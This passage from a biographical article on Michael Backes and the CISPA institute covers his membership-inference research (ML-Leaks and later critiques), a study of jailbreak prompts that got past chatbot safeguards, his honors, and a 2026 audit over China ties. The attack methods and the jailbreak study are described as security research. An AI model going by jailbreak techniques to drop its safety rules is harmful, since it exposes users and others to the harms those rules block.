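To reach this level, CISPA had to attract researchers who could also work in the United States, and it used a partnership with Stanford University to do so. According to CISPA, Backes had directed the CISPA-Stanford Center for Cybersecurity Research since 2016. The center's main offer was the Elite Research Career Program, in which young researchers spend time at Stanford and then return to Saarbrücken. CISPA also opened small branches in Hannover, Dortmund, Stuttgart and Munich so that leading scientists could work for it without moving to Saarland.

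### What Backes wanted the center for

While the center was still being founded, Backes gave an interview that Saarland Informatics Campus published as *It is urgent that we break free of this arms race*. He described a race in which researchers, manufacturers and lawmakers reacted to one security hole after another, while attackers were often a step ahead. As a result, he said, an organization that spent a lot of time and money on an attack would usually succeed. He argued that researchers should understand the root causes of security holes instead of patching them, and work out precise foundations for secure systems.

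He made the same point in *New Center*, a Helmholtz Association interview from around the time CISPA joined. A virus scanner looks for known attacks, whereas Backes preferred to design systems that make whole classes of attack impossible. His early protocol proofs had a similar aim, as they covered every efficient attacker instead of a list of known attacks.

It is also an argument for a large, permanent institute. Such foundations take years, and Backes wanted what he called a "critical mass" of researchers, enough to cover everything from theory to experiments with users. He conceded that CISPA was narrow by Helmholtz standards, but said this allowed it to cover its one subject completely. He did not promise complete security, saying that protective measures usually make a system less convenient and that people then get around them in insecure ways.

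Backes also rejected a national solution to cybersecurity. He said that researchers did not think in terms of national borders and that the problems they worked on were not confined by them. This openness became harder to defend from 2023 on, when others raised concerns about research security.

Backes expected the new center to produce more spin-off companies, which had never been his main focus. He admitted that the center could not match industry salaries, and said that people who put money first did not end up there. It could offer researchers the freedom to follow their interests, and cheap housing. He said a one-bedroom apartment in Silicon Valley took half a researcher's salary, while a spacious home in Saarland took a quarter.

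One of his examples was medical data. When thousands of people contribute their data to a study, nobody should be able to find out from the study who has which illness. CISPA had already set up a virtual center for such questions with the German Center for Neurodegenerative Diseases, another Helmholtz member, and this gave CISPA's researchers real cases to work on.

### Membership inference and ML-Leaks

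Encryption does not solve this problem, because the leak can come from a system's ordinary answers. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with a certain disease and lets others use it. Anyone who can work out that a person's record was in the training data, which is called membership inference, then knows that the person has the disease. Backes and three colleagues had shown in *Membership Privacy in MicroRNA-based Studies* (2016) that such inference threatens people who take part in biomedical studies, even if only summary statistics are published.

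Reza Shokri and colleagues brought the attack to machine learning in 2017. It exploits overfitting, the tendency of a model to do better on its training examples than on new ones. A model that sorts images typically returns a confidence score for each possible label. The highest score might be 0.99 for a training image and 0.70 for a similar new image. To learn the difference, they trained several "shadow models" that imitated the target. Since they had chosen the shadow models' training data, they knew which records were members and could train further models to recognize members by their scores. But their attacker needed to know how the target was built and have data much like the target's training data.

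*ML-Leaks* (2019), by Ahmed Salem, Yang Zhang, Mathias Humbert, Pascal Berrang, Mario Fritz and Backes, removed these requirements step by step. It described three attackers:

1. One has similar data but trains only a single shadow model. A second small model then learns to recognize members from the three highest confidence scores, sorted by size.
2. Another has no similar data and trains the shadow model on something unrelated, such as newsgroup posts when the target sorts images. This can work because the attack uses only the pattern of the scores, not their meaning.
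3. The last trains nothing. It calls a record x a member if max pᵢ(x) ≥ τ, where pᵢ(x) is the confidence score for label i and τ is a threshold. To choose τ, the attacker can feed the model random inputs, which were almost certainly not in its training data, and see how high their scores go.

Salem and colleagues tested the attacks on eight datasets. On CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small images in 100 categories, 95% of the records that the first attacker called members were members (precision), and it found 95% of all members (recall). The older method, with ten shadow models and 100 attack models, did no better. The attacks were much weaker on models that hardly overfitted. Salem and colleagues therefore proposed two defenses that reduce overfitting. One, dropout, randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and the other combines several models trained on different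 parts of the data.

Later work revised several assumptions behind these results. In the tests, half of the records came from the training data, so at a precision and recall of 0.95, the attack wrongly labels 5% of non-members as members. If an attacker checks 10,000 people, of whom only 100 are in the training data, he finds 95 of them but also mislabels 495 others, so only 16% of those he labels as members are in the training data.

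Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2022) that researchers should instead measure how many training records an attack identifies while wrongly flagging almost no others. Using a single threshold for all records does badly on this measure because some records are easy and get high scores whether or not the model was trained on them. Their attack compares each record's score with the scores expected from models trained with and without that record. At very low false-positive rates, it was about ten times as powerful as earlier attacks, but it works best with many shadow models, which *ML-Leaks* had tried to avoid.

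*ML-Leaks* relied on confidence scores, but in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2021), Zheng Li and Yang Zhang, both at CISPA, showed that the predicted label alone can be enough, so hiding the scores may not stop an attacker. He can test how much he has to change an input before the label changes, and training data tends to need larger changes.

Michael Duan and colleagues found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) that existing attacks on these models did barely better than guessing in most settings, partly because the models are trained on an enormous amount of text, most of it only about once. The simple attacks in *ML-Leaks* are thus a real danger for small, overfitted models but weaker evidence of risk for the largest ones.

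By then the group was also studying how people misuse language models. In 2024 Backes, his doctoral student Xinyue Shen and three colleagues published a study of jailbreak prompts they had collected from online communities. These prompts are meant to make chatbots ignore their safety rules, and the study found that the safeguards of the chatbots tested did not reliably work. In 2025 the paper won a SpringerOpen award for machine learning and security research, according to CISPA.

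It is hard to tell how much of this work was Backes's own. *ML-Leaks* lists him last of its six authors, a position that often goes to the head of a group. Yang Zhang, who became a leading scientist at CISPA, co-wrote both papers.

### Honors, 2018–2025

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) made Backes a fellow in 2018 for his contributions to IT security and privacy. It can name at most one in a thousand of its voting members a fellow each year, according to Saarland Informatics Campus' *A great honor*. Also in 2018, he received an honorary doctorate from the Université de Lorraine in France. He won the Karl Heinz Beckurts Prize, a German award for research with industrial uses, in 2019, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) named him a fellow in 2023. Academia Europaea elected him in 2025 and lists "Trustworthy AI" first among his fields, ahead of cryptography.

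At the end of 2025, Backes received two more honors, both from universities that worked closely with CISPA. One came on 6 November, when the Technical University of Munich (TUM) named him a Distinguished Affiliated Professor (Michely 2025, *CISPA-Director Professor Michael Backes receives TUM Distinguished Affiliated Professorship*). Eleven months earlier, he and TUM's president had signed a cooperation agreement that provided for honorary professorships for leading CISPA scientists (Michely 2024, *CISPA and Technical University of Munich start cooperation*).

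On 1 December Leibniz University Hannover gave him an honorary doctorate, the fourth that its faculty of electrical engineering and computer science had awarded. The university and CISPA had founded a joint center for industrial security that year, with €11 million from the state of Lower Saxony and the Volkswagen Foundation. In a speech quoted in *CISPA-Director Professor Michael Backes awarded honorary doctorate from Leibniz University Hannover*, Bodo Rosenhahn, a professor at the university, praised Backes's work on data protection in AI training and on the security of AI-generated content, but did not mention protocol proofs.

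## The 2026 audit and Backes's departure

When Backes received his last honors in late 2025, the federal research ministry was apparently still waiting for CISPA's strategy on research security, meaning measures that keep sensitive knowledge from reaching foreign states or militaries through research. Members of the opposition Greens set out the timeline in a formal inquiry to the government in August 2026. According to Asar, Lübcke and colleagues (2026), in *Forschungssicherheit in Deutschland*, an answer the ministry gave in parliament suggests that security agencies had told it in 2023 about continuing concerns over CISPA. The ministry then reportedly asked for the strategy, but CISPA did not present one to its supervisory board until 10 June 2026, more than two years later.

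The Greens inferred the 2023 warning from the ministry's answer, and they did not say exactly what had worried the agencies. When the strategy finally arrived, the ministry told CISPA to start implementing it immediately and to bring a plan with milestones to the next board meeting.

On 2 June, eight days before the board saw the strategy, the ministry had publicly raised the prospect of a permanent funding increase of about €45 million a year, equal to four-fifths of CISPA's institutional funding for 2025. The Greens asked whether the ministry knew then that the security agencies reportedly believed CISPA had failed to dispel fundamental concerns. If the agencies did warn the ministry in 2023, it offered the money before seeing any plan to deal with the problem.

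### The Handelsblatt report

On 18 June the business newspaper Handelsblatt published an investigation into CISPA's links with China through joint research projects, joint publications and visits by guest researchers. According to osna.fm's English summary of the story, *German Research Ministry Demands Investigation into Cispa's Alleged Ties to China*, CISPA had reportedly worked with Chinese scientists linked to military circles and with universities that may be on US sanctions lists.

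The Greens raised the allegations as questions to the government, not as findings. Citing Handelsblatt, they asked whether funding from two Chinese state research programs had gone to CISPA or affiliated groups since 2019, and what rights to the results came with that funding. They also asked how many CISPA researchers had scholarships from the China Scholarship Council, a state agency whose statutes, they wrote, include a duty of loyalty to the state. Finally, they asked whether anyone had checked whether sensitive joint publications complied with export control and sanctions law before they appeared. The topics they listed were manipulation of AI models, backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and flaws in firmware, the software built into devices.

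The ministry first promised a quick clarification, as *Forschungsministerium verlangt Aufklärung von Cispa* (2026) reported. A spokesperson said the shareholders (the federal government and Saarland) would start a comprehensive review as part of the new security strategy.

That did not satisfy politicians for long. Marc Henrichmann of the Christian Democrats (CDU), who chairs the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, called the matter a security issue of the highest priority if the reports were true, according to osna.fm's *German Politicians Worry Over CISPA's China Ties Amid Security Concerns*. He was concerned that researchers connected to the Chinese military had been involved in published work on vulnerabilities, attacks on AI systems and disinformation. osna.fm's *Security Scrutiny* reported that the Social Democrats (SPD) wanted to take the case to the Bundestag's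 digital committee, and that the CDU in Saarland wanted to take it to a committee of the state parliament. Anke Rehlinger, Saarland's minister-president and deputy chair of the board responsible for supervising CISPA, favored an external investigation, according to the news story *Rehlinger*.

### Release from duties

On 22 June, four days after the Handelsblatt report, the shareholders ordered an external special audit and released Backes from his operational duties until further notice. CISPA's collaborations with China were also paused. Backes's release was revocable, and it was neither a dismissal nor a finding against him. The audit had not yet begun.

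The Greens later asked which findings had led to the release. A week earlier, the far-right AfD had asked the government a similar question in *Forschungssicherheit in der Helmholtz-Gemeinschaft*, an inquiry by Rupp, Jünger and colleagues (2026).

The ministry said a forensic team from the auditor KPMG would investigate possible impermissible transfers of knowledge to China. According to Handelsblatt, someone who had investigated Wirecard, the payments company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2020, would examine the collaborations. The Greens asked whether the auditors would also examine the ministry's own conduct on CISPA's supervisory board. The question was reasonable because the ministry represented the larger of the two shareholders that had ordered the audit.

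Little information came out over the summer. On 8 September the government confirmed that the audit was meant to establish to what extent information had flowed to China, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Sonderprüfung zu Vorgängen am CISPA Helmholtz-Zentrum* (2026). Deutscher Bundestag's *Kein neuer Stand zum möglichen Wissensabfluss im Fall CISPA* (2026) reported that nine days later the government declined to give further details, to avoid pre-empting the result.

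### The figure of 18 out of 19

The Greens, repeating a figure from the press coverage, wrote that Backes's research group had recruited 18 of its 19 members from China, and asked how the group had selected them. The AfD's inquiry, citing a report of 22 June on Die Zeit's website, gives the same figure for a group working on IT security, privacy and AI, but doesn't name Backes. It also mentions a second group made up entirely of Chinese scientists.

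The Greens' inquiry described the 18 as scientists "from China", while the AfD's described them as members "of Chinese origin", a term that could include people who grew up in Germany or hold German passports. The difference matters because both parties based part of their concern on citizenship. A 2017 Chinese law can require citizens to cooperate with the country's intelligence services, and the AfD cited Germany's domestic intelligence agency on this point.

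Neither nationality nor origin is evidence of wrongdoing. The law covers what the Chinese state might demand of someone, so it doesn't show that the person has done anything. At most, the figure is a reason to ask how the group recruited and what its members could access. A group can also become lopsided innocently, for example when members recommend former classmates.

### What the auditors found

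KPMG presented its results on 22 September. The report, about 400 pages long, is classified, so the public knows it only from what officials and journalists have said.

The next day Dorothee Bär, the federal research minister, said the central finding was that security-relevant knowledge could have left CISPA at any time, though it was not yet possible to confirm or rule out that any had, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Bär stellt erste Ergebnisse der CISPA-Sonderprüfung vor* (2026). Rhein-Zeitung's *Prüfer* (2026) reported that the auditors also concluded the center had not protected its data sufficiently. They reportedly also objected to its cooperation with partners they considered risky.

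These findings do not clear CISPA, but they also do not establish espionage, which would require someone to have deliberately obtained or passed on secrets for a foreign state. Weak protection may be part of why the main question stayed open. If an institute does not record who opens or copies its files, an auditor who arrives years later may be unable to prove whether anyone took data. The AfD had asked about such records, including whether CISPA could detect mass downloads and unusual access to source code.

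Backes had wanted CISPA to make whole classes of attack impossible instead of reacting to known ones. By that standard, the center's safeguards failed even if no knowledge reached China.

The findings concern the center's safeguards and its choice of partners. They do not include any claim that Backes passed on protected knowledge or broke the law. As chair of the management, he shared responsibility for how CISPA was organized, including the late security strategy, but that is a question of leadership, separate from whether he did anything improper as a researcher.

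Backes replied in a statement on LinkedIn that exchanging information is the aim of scientific cooperation. This is a fair point about much of CISPA's work. Its researchers published hundreds of conference papers a year, and anyone, including the Chinese military, can read a published attack on an AI model, whether or not the paper has a Chinese co-author.

But the argument does not cover everything a project partner may receive. A partner may see results months before publication, before the manufacturer has fixed the flaw they describe, and may also get source code, data and practical know-how that never appear in a paper. KPMG was looking for impermissible outflows, and the aim of exchanging information does not show which exchanges were permissible.

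The audit cost the federal government about €1.7 million, according to *Bund zahlt 1,7 Millionen Euro für Cispa-Sonderprüfung* (2026), which cites a government answer from November. This is about 3% of CISPA's institutional funding for 2025.

### The parting

Backes left within days of the results of the special audit. CISPA announced the decision on its *Management* page under the heading "CISPA and Professor Michael Backes mutually agree to part ways". It placed the agreement after the audit results but did not say that they caused it. CISPA's wording means that both sides consented, but leaves open who proposed the separation. It is a better guide than some other accounts, which call his departure a resignation, because the center was a party to the agreement.

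Backes had led CISPA in its various forms for about 15 years, though he was released from his duties for the last three months. Kevin Streit, who had managed the company with him since 2021, remained chief operating officer and a member of the executive board.

The agreement was between Backes and CISPA. Other institutions had given him his professorship in Saarbrücken and his title in Munich, which made him a member of the Technical University's School of Computation, Information and Technology, according to Michely.

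### Oversight and secrecy

The ministry's critics argued that it had been responsible for supervising CISPA. When a Green member of parliament had asked about this, the ministry pointed to the supervisory board, the scientific advisory board, an annual check of how CISPA spent its grants, and preventive work by the interior ministry, the domestic intelligence agency and the federal police. It is doubtful whether these would have been enough. A check of the accounts, for example, would not show whether the host of a trip works for an army. The Greens asked what the ministry had done between 2023 and June 2026 about the agencies' concerns.

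The shareholders also restricted the supervisory board's rights before the audit was complete. In *Wiarda-Newsletter (37/26)*, Jan-Martin Wiarda (2026), a journalist who covers education and research policy, reported that the ministry had explained this step in more detail for the first time. He found that its answer left questions open and contained contradictions. The step shifted power from a board that included outside scientists and managers toward the two governments, whose own supervision was in dispute.

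The secrecy also drew criticism. The Bundestag's research committee discussed the case on 7 October, but nothing about the discussion became public. The opposition objected, and *Maulkorb für Forschungspolitiker* (Ronzheimer 2026) described it as the latest stage of a "galloping" secrecy in German research policy. Because the whole report is secret, outsiders cannot check the minister's summary or see what the auditors wrote about Backes. There are good reasons to withhold parts of such a report, which may describe weaknesses that an attacker could still use or name researchers who have done nothing wrong.

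### The wider debate

CISPA soon became a test case for German research policy. In late June, Martin Keller, president of the Helmholtz Association, called for strict rules on dealing with states such as China, according to *Helmholtz-Gemeinschaft will klare Regeln für China-Kooperation* (2026). On 16 July, Handelsblatt published another investigation, into leading researchers elsewhere in Germany with sensitive contacts in China. The Greens took it as evidence that CISPA was not an isolated case. *Politiker fordern Sicherheitscheks für Forschungseinrichtungen* (2026) reported that, after the audit, politicians from the SPD, the CDU and the Greens demanded a nationwide review of research security.

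The governing parties disagreed about what should follow. The parliamentary group of the CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU, drafted a ten-point plan. Wiarda, who reported on the plan while it was still unpublished, described it as severe. The SPD responded with its own paper. The party also wants more binding rules and a larger role for the security agencies, but with much tighter limits on state intervention. Under its proposal, research institutions would keep their autonomy, and decisions would be made case by case according to risk.

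Wiarda described the dispute as a search for the right balance between research security and academic freedom. A case-by-case review at CISPA would cover each project's subject, the partner institution and the material to be shared. CISPA could then stop work with a military university while allowing a Chinese doctoral student in Saarbrücken to continue. Such reviews require expertise and staff, and they work only if done before the collaboration starts.

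Some of that expertise is supposed to come from a new National Platform for Research Security. The Wissenschaftsrat (2026), the German science council that advises the federal and state governments, says it has taken on the platform's service office and that the start-up phase began with the steering committee's first meeting.
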